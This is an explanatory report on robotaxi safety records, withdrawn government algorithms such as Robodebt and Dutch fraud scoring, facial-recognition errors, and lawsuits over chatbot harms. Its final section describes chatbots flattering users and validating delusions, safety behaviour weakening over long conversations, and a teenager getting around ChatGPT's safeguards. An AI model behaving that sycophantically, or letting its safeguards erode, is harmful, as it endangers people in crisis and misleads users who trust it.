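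Cruise met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. The DMV wrote in its suspension order that Cruise had failed to disclose the pullover manoeuvre, which "may have caused" further injury. Cruise replied that it had shown the agency the full video. Its claim to have been open looks weaker since November 2024, when the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had given the national road safety regulator a false report of the crash and agreed to pay $500,000.

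The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment on 24 October. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cited unreasonable risk to the public and set no end date. Cruise was still allowed to test with a human at the wheel. It also halted its driverless taxis in the rest of the country. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the time and money it would take to expand in a competitive market.

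Both the crash and the company's conduct counted against Cruise. The DMV doubted that the cars could respond safely when a pedestrian was involved. It was already worried about them, and had halved Cruise's fleet of 300 that August after one hit a fire truck, according to NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023). Yet Cruise kept its permits for three weeks after the woman's injury. In its order, the DMV treated the omission as a danger in itself, because an agency that relies on a company's account of a crash cannot judge the cars if the account is incomplete. California left Waymo's permits alone, so the punishment applied to one company rather than to all driverless cars.

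### Waymo against human drivers

Waymo, a sister company of Google, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. It compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It counts every crash, regardless of fault.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
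|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | −82% |
| Injury, at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Injury, one vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

The result depends on the benchmark for human drivers. Waymo starts with police records and traffic counts for the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Those districts tend to be dense and relatively dangerous, which raises the human crash rate, but a comparison with quieter streets would be unfair to Waymo. Waymo also raises the human count of injury crashes because drivers fail to report an estimated 32% of them to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

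An objection that is harder to answer is that the average driver is easy to beat, because the average includes drunk drivers, teenagers and people in old cars without modern brakes. Waymo answers that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. It does cite a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that compared its cars with recent models driven by people. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those newer cars and 92% fewer than human-driven cars of all ages, so better equipment explains little of the gap.

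About half of driverless crashes involve an empty car, where nobody inside can be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined crash reports from all American operators and found that people were injured in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes, compared with 66% of similar human ones. For occupied driverless cars the figure was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Empty cars reduce the harm done once a crash has happened, but they cannot explain why Waymo's airbags go off so much less often than those in human-driven cars, because Waymo's airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside.

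*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, by IIHS, a research institute that American insurers fund, checked the main claim using about 50 million driverless miles from between 2021 and 2024. It found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost exactly Waymo's own figure, and 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. The reduction in reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher. The Austin figure is weak evidence because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag. The San Francisco result is harder to dismiss. Waymo's own figure for the city is a 90% reduction, but it counts only crashes with injuries and uses the weighted benchmark.

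Driverless cars also crash in different ways from cars driven by people. Jang found that turns across oncoming traffic and single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of driverless cars' collisions than of human drivers'. In rear-end crashes that caused real damage or injury, the driverless car was usually the one in front. Such studies rely partly on accounts written by the companies, and the wording may matter. Jang used a language model to classify which vehicle had struck the other, based on these reports. In 26 cases the recorded point of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven of them that way.

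### How many miles would prove that robotaxis save lives?

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so it takes far more driving to measure them. Two researchers at the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out in 2016 how far a fleet would have to go without killing anyone to show that it was no deadlier than people. Human drivers in the United States were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet exactly that dangerous has a small chance of a death in each mile, and its chance of avoiding one shrinks as the miles mount up. Kalra and Paddock looked for the distance *n* at which that chance falls to 5%:

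(1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet that drives this far without a death has therefore shown, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the human one. But the human rate changes. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, a paper by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, gives 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles for 2024, which lowers the distance required to about 250 million miles.

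Waymo's cars had driven just under 275 million miles by the end of June 2026. The company had earlier said they were driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, they would have passed 275 million in early July and reached roughly 360 million by the start of December.

But the formula requires that nobody has died, and people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person was killed. Waymo was blameless, but the human death rate also includes crashes in which one of the drivers was blameless, so a fair comparison has to count such deaths on both sides. The same method, extended to fleets with some deaths, gives longer distances:

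| Deaths so far | Miles needed for 95% confidence | When Waymo would get there at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | July 2026 |
| 1 | 435 million | April 2027 |
| 2 | 578 million | December 2027 |
| 3 | 711 million | August 2028 |

The dates are only a guide, because the national rate is a poor match for Waymo's driving. The national rate includes fast rural roads, where crashes are deadlier than on city streets. It also includes each death only once, even when two vehicles collided, while a single fleet's record includes every death in any crash involving one of its cars.

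Showing that robotaxis are safer than people can take much longer than showing that they are no worse. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles to detect a 20% reduction in deaths with reasonable reliability. At Waymo's pace, that would take more than 50 years. A larger reduction could be detected sooner. If Waymo's cars cut deaths by 80%, the company would have a better than four-in-five chance of proving that they are safer after about 580 million miles.

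Nobody can yet say with 95% confidence that Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Waymo agrees that its cars have driven too few miles to tell, and it does not publish a separate comparison for deaths. It offers indirect evidence from a simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The fall in serious injuries is better evidence, because it comes from real roads and deaths usually happen in the same sorts of crash as serious injuries.

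Whether driverless cars reduce injuries is settled, at least on the streets where Waymo operates. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take 161 million miles of driving to show a 20% reduction. Waymo's cars have driven much further than that, and the reduction is about 80%.

### Recalls and investigations

Waymo's cars have kept making alarming mistakes, several of them after the company thought it had fixed the problem. In Atlanta and Austin they drove past school buses that had stopped with red lights flashing. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025, which meant sending the fleet new code, and said every car had the correction by 17 November. Almost a year later the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened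 after the supposed fix. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

In January 2026 a Waymo hit a student on foot in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The NTSB and NHTSA both opened investigations.

Driverless cars have had the most trouble on freeways. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported that Waymo issued the recall in June 2026, after some cars had passed ramp-closure signs. In November the California DMV barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reported that three had driven into closed zones near Burlingame and another had tried to get past a police car that was holding back traffic.

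Waymo issued two more recalls days later, covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One dealt with closed freeway lanes and the other with cars that failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand. Waymo said the closed-lane fault had caused no collisions or injuries, and that it was still working on a remedy.

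These failures are compatible with Waymo's good crash record because Waymo's comparison counts only crashes. A car that passes a school bus without hitting a child is a near miss, so it isn't counted. The comparison also covers only surface streets, so it doesn't show how safe the cars are on freeways, where higher speeds make a mistake more likely to kill. Being able to repair every car at once helps only if the repair works.

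Human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally, and may do so more often than Waymo's cars. NHTSA can demand a repair without comparing the two, because the law requires every driver to stop.

### Who opposes robotaxis, and what would delay cost?

City officials have been among the most persistent critics. San Francisco had asked the state to make robotaxis meet safety requirements before they could expand in the city. In *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu welcomed the suspension and again urged the state to reverse its approval of unlimited expansion. The city's fire chief complained the same year that driverless cars were blocking fire engines and driving into emergency scenes. Crash statistics cannot be used to rebut that complaint, because they do not count patients who die waiting for a delayed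 ambulance.

Residents have protested too, sometimes over a single event. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025) describes how Jackie Fielder, a member of San Francisco's governing board, called for local votes on robotaxis after Waymos killed animals in the city. The Teamsters, a union that represents many professional drivers, has campaigned for laws requiring a human on board. The union cites safety, but its members would lose work even to a perfectly safe robotaxi. In 2023 California's legislature passed a union-backed bill covering heavy driverless trucks, but the governor vetoed it.

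Outright bans usually come from states, which in much of the country decide who may drive. As of 2025, New York's law still required a person at the wheel, which kept commercial robotaxis out. California has instead limited particular companies, fleet sizes and roads. California's approach fits the evidence better because the companies' records differ so much, but it depends on regulators finding out quickly when something goes wrong.

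Supporters reply that keeping safer cars off the road hurts people too. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of state road safety officials, complained in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that the public expects driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the toll of human driving, which was 39,345 deaths in the United States in 2024. Smart Cities Dive reported that Adkins also wants people to judge the technology by data from millions of miles, not by "a single viral video".

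Waymo calculated that, at 4 million miles a week, it was preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. If that is right, pausing its service for a year would lead to about 45 more of these crashes. The estimate assumes that average drivers would cover the same miles instead, but some passengers would take a bus or stay at home, and robotaxis also drive empty between fares. Even so, at Waymo's injury rate, its cars would cause more injury crashes than they prevented only if they drove more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced.

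Waymo also cites RAND modelling in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much better ones. The argument works only if the cars are already safer, and Uber's in 2018 almost certainly were not. As of December 2025, according to Scanlon and colleagues, only one company had published enough data for a rigorous comparison. Regulators can therefore estimate the harm from delaying Waymo on city streets, but they have no comparable figures for its competitors or for its own cars on freeways.

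## Why did governments withdraw some of their algorithms?

California was regulating a company when it suspended Cruise, but governments also use software themselves to make decisions about citizens. Withdrawing that software usually means admitting that they were at fault. Australia took about four years to stop using a debt-collection system, while England dropped an exam-grading system after four days.

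### Robodebt

Australians on benefits have to report their income every fortnight, and the less they earn, the more they receive. From 2015 the government checked these reports against tax records, which showed only what each person had earned over the year. The scheme, known as Robodebt, divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that if the average was higher than the reported income, the agency asked the person to prove that they had not under-reported. If they couldn't, it demanded money back.

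Averaging annual income gives wrong results for anyone whose income varies. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost their job and truthfully reported no income for the next 13 fortnights. The average over the year is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden A$1,000 every fortnight while on benefits.

Officials had good reason to expect this. In 2014 they compared debts calculated by averaging with debts calculated by hand, and just over 95% differed, according to a summary of the royal commission's 2023 report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Some of those differences may have been small. But government lawyers also warned that year that averaging might not comply with the law, and the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging.

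*Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for a royal commission, estimated that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after being caught up in the scheme. It was confident there had been other such deaths, though nobody knew how many.

The Conversation's *Robodebt not only broke the laws of the land* calculates that about 80% of the averaged debts were false, because the government gave up some 470,000 out of 567,000. That is the share the government had no right to claim, which differs slightly from the share of cases in which nothing was owed. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) has a category for people who, when officials recalculated their debts without relying on averaging alone, owed at least as much as had already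 been collected.

News stories and complaints had exposed the problem by the end of 2016, but the scheme ran for almost three more years. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government, found in April 2017 that the scheme was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that a senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation, and that another misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal. A tribunal began ruling against averaged debts in March 2017, but it did not publish such decisions and the department did not appeal, so each ruling helped only the person who brought the case.

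Two women then took the government to the Federal Court. The department recalculated the first woman's debt five days after she sued, and the royal commission concluded that the government was trying to avoid a ruling on whether averaging was legal. In September 2019 the government's Solicitor-General advised that averaging was not legal. Ministers stopped raising debts from averaging alone that November and closed the scheme in June 2020.

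Robodebt lost money. The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.8 billion, but the royal commission calculated that the scheme saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million. The cost rose further in June 2026, when the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation, which The New Daily (2026) reported would go to about 125,000 registered claimants.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

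In 2013, the Dutch tax authority introduced a model that scored childcare benefit applications by how likely they were to be incorrect or fraudulent, and officials investigated those with high scores. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) found that the model treated nationality as a risk factor, so applicants who were not Dutch were more likely to come under suspicion.

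Parents who had made small mistakes in their paperwork often had to repay everything they had received. Heikkilä reports in Politico that Chermaine Leysner, a mother of three, received a bill for more than €100,000. She spent nine years dealing with it, fell into depression and separated from her children's father. The scandal had tens of thousands of victims.

The model was only partly to blame. It selected people for investigation, but officials decided that they had committed fraud, and a harsh reading of the law turned small errors into ruinous debts. Leysner's bill arrived in 2012, before the model existed. Critics who blame the whole scandal on the algorithm therefore overstate their case, although its scoring did discriminate.

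Parents, a lawyer for some of them, two members of parliament and journalists at RTL Nieuws and Trouw uncovered the affair over several years. The tax authority stopped using the model in 2020. That December a parliamentary inquiry described the affair as an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned on 15 January 2021. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, stayed on as caretaker and won the election two months later. This kind of profiling continued after the scandal. In May 2026 a Dutch commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026).

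### England's exam grades

England cancelled its school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. Teachers instead estimated a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject from strongest to weakest. Ofqual, the exams regulator, expected the estimates to be generous, so it used a formula to make grades similar to those of earlier years. For each subject at each school, it calculated a set of grades from the school's results over the previous three years, adjusted for how well the current pupils had done in earlier exams. It then assigned these grades to pupils in the teachers' ranking order.

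A brilliant pupil at a school that had never had a top grade was therefore unlikely to get one. The formula was also unreliable for very small classes, so Ofqual used teachers' estimates instead. Small classes are more common in private schools, so their pupils benefited.

When A-level results came out on 13 August, about 39% of grades were lower than the teachers had estimated. Some pupils lost university places, and people protested outside the education ministry. On 17 August the government let pupils use their teachers' estimate if it was higher.

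The 39% figure isn't an error rate, because nobody knows what the pupils would have scored in exams and Ofqual was right that the teachers' estimates were generous. When the teachers' grades were restored, about 38% of entries received an A or A*, up from 25% in 2019. The better objection is that the formula judged pupils by the results of earlier pupils at their school.

### Were these failures of AI?

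Only the Dutch model used machine learning, the kind of AI that learns from examples. Ofqual's formula was a statistical adjustment designed by people, and Robodebt's central calculation was simply division. Anton van den Hengel, who directs an AI research centre in Adelaide, argues in GovTech Review's *AI not to blame for Robodebt failures* that Robodebt involved no AI, only a bad human decision applied at scale. *The Automated Welfare State*, a scholarly chapter on social services, instead treats all automated decision-making as a subset of AI.

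Van den Hengel is right about the technology. Robodebt is not evidence of how accurate machine learning is, since a clerk doing the calculations by hand would have got the same wrong answers. This makes it a poor example for critics who cite it as proof that AI makes mistakes. Experiments suggest that the public also overgeneralises from failures of government AI.

The Robodebt scheme is better evidence about what happens when governments automate decisions of any kind. A clerk who had to calculate each debt by hand might have noticed that the results made no sense, and could not have sent out hundreds of thousands of letters. The royal commission called the removal of people from the process a key factor in the harm. The scheme also reversed the burden of proof, so people had to find old payslips to show that they owed nothing. An agency could repeat both mistakes with a far more sophisticated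 system, and would then find it harder to explain to people why the software had selected them. In *Robodebt*, Moynihan gives a similar warning to governments that hope to replace staff with AI, but rejects the conclusion that all automation is bad.

### Facial recognition and wrongful arrests

Police facial recognition uses machine learning. The software converts a face into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists for other photographs. It reports a possible match when two lists are more similar than a chosen threshold. With a higher threshold, the software produces fewer false matches but misses more of the people police are looking for. Police use it to search a database after a crime or, in live facial recognition, to scan passers-by for people on a watchlist.

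Before Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020, facial recognition software had matched his old driving licence photo to a blurry image of a man stealing watches. Officers then showed a set of photos that included his to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video, and the contractor picked him out. This wasn't independent confirmation, because the software had selected Williams for his resemblance to the thief. He spent about 30 hours in custody. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit agreed not to arrest anyone based on a facial recognition result alone, or on a photo line-up that follows directly from one.

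In January 2025 the Washington Post counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after false matches by facial recognition software. Most of those arrested were Black. Police had often skipped basic checks, such as asking for an alibi. The true number of wrongful arrests is probably higher, since police don't always tell defendants that they used the software. That April, New York police arrested another man, Trevis Williams, although he was eight inches taller than the suspect the victim had described and his phone's location data placed him miles away.

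The best-known evidence of racial bias is a 2018 study by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. But they tested software that classifies faces as male or female, which is a different task from finding a suspect. In 2019, the US standards agency NIST ran a more relevant test on 189 algorithms that match faces. Many falsely matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, though some of the most accurate showed little difference.

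The technology has improved a great deal since then. With good photographs, the best algorithms in NIST's tests now fail to find the right person in well under 1% of searches. But police don't always use the best algorithms or have good photographs. In December 2025 the British government published tests of the software its police were using to search their national database. When the person in the photo was not in the database, the software still returned a match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. For Black women the figure was 9.9%.

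Police leaders had earlier raised the threshold to reduce this bias. The share of searches that produced a possible match then fell from 56% to 14%, and the leaders reversed the change after forces complained that they were losing leads. The government said it had bought a replacement algorithm that showed no significant bias in tests.

### The police case, and the retreat from bans

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police and other agencies from using facial recognition. By 2020, 13 cities had such bans, according to *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a study of government systems that officials had paused or cancelled. The researchers classed many of these bans as pre-emptive, but cautioned that the police may already have been trying the technology.

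Police argue that a facial recognition match is only a lead, like an anonymous tip, and that other ways of identifying suspects also lead to mistakes. Mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to well over half of the American convictions that DNA evidence later overturned. New York's police ran 9,850 searches in 2019 and found 2,510 possible matches, including matches in 68 murder cases and 66 rape cases. Only a handful of wrongful arrests are known across the country, which suggests that they are rare, given that one city runs thousands of searches a year. The actual failure rate is unknown, though, because nobody counts all the searches or all the wrongful arrests.

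London's police have better figures for live facial recognition. In the year to September 2025 they scanned more than three million faces and made 962 arrests. The software gave ten false alerts, about one for every 300,000 faces, and officers can usually resolve a false alert by checking the person's identity on the spot. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. The police called the number too small to be meaningful, but it is suggestive. Had the software treated everyone alike, the chance of eight or more being Black would have been about 0.3% if a third of the passers-by were Black, and about 5% if half were.

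Several American governments have relaxed their rules on facial recognition, often in response to rising crime. New Orleans, which had banned the technology in 2020, allowed it again in 2022 for violent crimes. Virginia replaced a near-total ban on local police use with regulated use the same year, and California let a three-year moratorium on facial recognition in police body cameras expire. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had sought to get around their cities' bans by asking other police forces to run searches for them.

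Use of facial recognition grew in 2025 and 2026. American immigration officers began scanning faces in the street with a phone app, and in January 2026 the British government announced plans to increase its live facial recognition vans from 10 to 50. The European Union, by contrast, restricted live use by police in its AI Act, with exceptions for serious crimes.

### How often do governments cancel, and why?

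Redden and colleagues looked for cancelled systems in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, mostly in 2020, by asking experts for examples and searching news reports and official documents. They found 61 cases, including 32 in policing and law, 12 in detecting benefit fraud and 5 in child protection. Governments cancelled 31 systems after putting them into use, 9 after a pilot and 3 during development. The other 18 cases were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums. The researchers recorded every factor that seemed to have contributed to each decision, so most cases appear more than once in this table.

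| Factor in the decision | Systems, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| The agency doubted that the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |

The most common reason was that the system was ineffective, which may surprise critics who focus on bias. But an agency under pressure from campaigners and lawyers may prefer to give ineffectiveness as its reason for dropping a tool. Of the 31 systems already in use, 18 ended after a government review or a legal challenge.

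The study can't show how often government algorithms fail, because few governments publish a list of the systems they use and agencies may have quietly dropped many systems that the study missed. A later study, *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) by Johnson and colleagues, has the same limitation because it also started from known cases, 40 in all, from companies as well as governments. It describes a typical sequence in which somebody discovers the system, works out what is wrong with it and publicises the problem before the operator begins to discuss changes and decide whether to stop using it.

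### What made withdrawal possible

Each of the three systems that assessed benefits or exams was run by a single agency, so a minister or senior official could stop it with one instruction. Bans on facial recognition are harder to enforce because many police forces and companies have the software.

The victims also knew something had happened to them. Robodebt sent people a demand for a specific sum, and every A-level pupil in England received a grade. Dutch parents knew the tax authority was accusing them, but they could not see that a risk score had helped select them.

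Governments responded more to the visibility of the harm than to its severity. English pupils all got their results on the same morning and could compare them with their teachers' expectations, and newspapers were supporting them within hours. Robodebt's victims received their letters one at a time. Many were poor or ill, and ministers were telling the public that the scheme recovered money from people who didn't deserve it.

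Courts and journalists could force governments to release information. Robodebt's victims settled their first class action before the royal commission published internal documents, and this new evidence led them to seek the extra A$475 million. Lighthouse Reports (2023), a group of investigative journalists, asked dozens of cities about the software they used to detect welfare fraud. Only Rotterdam agreed to share its code, and it handed over the machine-learning model only when it faced possible court action.

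Withdrawal was also easier because officials had another way to do the work. Australia could go back to asking for evidence of people's earnings in each fortnight, and England already had its teachers' grades. Both alternatives had drawbacks. The teachers' grades left some universities with far more students than they had planned for. Robodebt's designers had expected most people to deal with their cases online, and when that failed the department had to hire many temporary staff, even before the scheme ended.

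## What have harms to chatbot users led to?

Families have sued over deaths that they blame on chatbots, and nine American states have sued OpenAI. Neither of the two leading private lawsuits has produced a ruling on whether a chatbot caused a death. Companies and legislators have also limited what chatbots may do, above all with children, but no developer has withdrawn a major chatbot the way England dropped its exam formula.

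### How a chatbot could make a crisis worse

Chatbots tend to agree with their users because developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people like agreement. Researchers call this sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days of releasing it because it flattered users too much.

Flattery is more dangerous for someone developing a delusion. The person describes a suspicion, the chatbot returns a more elaborate version of it, and the person takes that as confirmation. Two lawsuits allege this happened to Soelberg, a former tech worker who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, one suit alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that his mother was spying on him, and the other that it convinced him he was a "warrior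 with divine purpose".

Safeguards can also weaken as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI acknowledged in an August 2025 blog post that ChatGPT might correctly point to a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages might give an answer that its training should have prevented. A model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so hundreds of dark messages can probably lead it to depart from the behaviour its developers intended.

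Some users become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) reviews research on Replika, an app that provides an artificial friend or partner. Many users found friendship and support in it, but some had trouble stopping, and users described intense feelings of loss when the company changed or ended the relationship. One study in the review identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely but had more signs of problematic use, which measuring loneliness alone would not have revealed.

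Bad advice can hurt people who are not in distress. Bowen Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT helped their daughter stop taking her epilepsy medicine before she died. No court has tested the claim (EconoTimes, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, 2026).

### Garcia and Raine

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversation with a character on Character.AI, an app where users chat with invented personalities. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the app, its founders and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment.

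The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the defendants also settled four other cases. They did not disclose the terms, according to The Sun Daily's *Google and Character.AI settle lawsuits over teen suicide linked to AI chatbot* (2026). Companies settle for many reasons, including to avoid a trial where a grieving parent would testify, so the agreement doesn't establish that the chatbot caused Setzer's death.

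Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, used ChatGPT for schoolwork before he began discussing suicide with it. He died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they also argue OpenAI could have ended such conversations automatically, just as it already blocked requests for copyrighted material.

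OpenAI replied in court that ChatGPT had urged Raine to seek help more than 100 times, that he had thought about suicide for years before using it, and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around the safeguards. Both accounts could be accurate, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a crisis line and still give a harmful answer later. The chat logs are unusually detailed evidence of what the software wrote, but nobody can tell from them what Raine would have done without it.

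Fortune (2025) reported that seven more suits were filed against OpenAI in November 2025 on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs alleged that the company had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reported that a California court grouped twelve cases against the company in February 2026. The group includes the Raines' suit and had grown to 33 cases by December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

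The two sides in San Francisco are still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can win by showing that a defect in its design caused the harm, even if OpenAI took reasonable care. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would require the families to show that the company was careless. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, wrote that the litigation could last for years.

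OpenAI has also been sued over a user's violence against other people. A woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company answered that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone.

### Florida and the eight states

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on 1 June 2026, and also sued Sam Altman personally. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT has helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and made children addicted. The state also blames ChatGPT for public humiliations of professionals and a loss of critical thinking, which are much weaker grounds for a safety objection. It wants civil penalties and a ban on collecting certain data from children under 13 without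 a parent's consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. The main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that the company told the public its products were safe when they were not. The states' examples include suicide, violence, delusions, dangerous medical advice and bad tax advice. They also accuse OpenAI of using sycophancy and imitated emotion to keep people talking, and of collecting children's data without proper consent.

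This approach avoids some of the difficulty the families face. Consumer protection law generally lets a state win by proving that a company misled the public, without proving that the product caused a particular death. A victory for the states would therefore establish that OpenAI's advertising was deceptive, but might provide little evidence of how often ChatGPT harms people.

The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT as well as penalties and damages. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they also want restrictions on developing self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models share human values. That restriction is based on the fear of losing control of AI, so a teenager's death is not evidence for it.

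OpenAI says no system can be perfect but that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take a break. It wants rules that cover the whole industry. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the company introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter safeguards, two months before the states sued.

### What OpenAI's figures on distressed users mean

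In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Another 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so the Australian Psychological Society put the two groups at 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

Critics often cite the first number as a measure of harm, but it only counts people who expressed distress to ChatGPT. Some were suicidal before they opened the app, and some may have felt better afterwards. Worldwide, about nine people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's users were typical of the world's population, about 1,400 of them would die by suicide every week even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone:

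800,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 ÷ 52 ≈ 1,400

If ChatGPT caused or prevented 70 deaths a week, that would matter a great deal, but it would change the total by only 5%, and the 1.2 million figure could stay the same. The few dozen lawsuits cannot show ChatGPT's overall effect on suicides either, because some people who kill themselves will have used it recently whether or not it contributed. To measure that effect, researchers would have to compare similar people with and without access to a chatbot, or follow the same people from before they began using one.

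OpenAI published the estimates alongside an update to its model. It said in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. In its tests, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27% to 92% for prompts about psychosis and from 77% to 91% for prompts about suicide, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI had chosen difficult prompts, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower. But the old score for psychosis suggests the families' complaint about delusions described a real weakness, and the updated model still gave poor answers to roughly one in eleven of the difficult prompts about suicide.

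### What controlled studies have found

The best evidence of benefit comes from a chatbot built for therapy. In 2025 Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College tested Therabot on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned about half to use the chatbot for four weeks and put the rest on a waiting list. Depressed participants who used Therabot improved by 6.1 points on a standard questionnaire, against 2.6 for those who waited, a large effect. But people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, staff monitored the conversations, and the trial excluded people who were actively suicidal or psychotic, so the result doesn't carry over to an unsupervised general chatbot.

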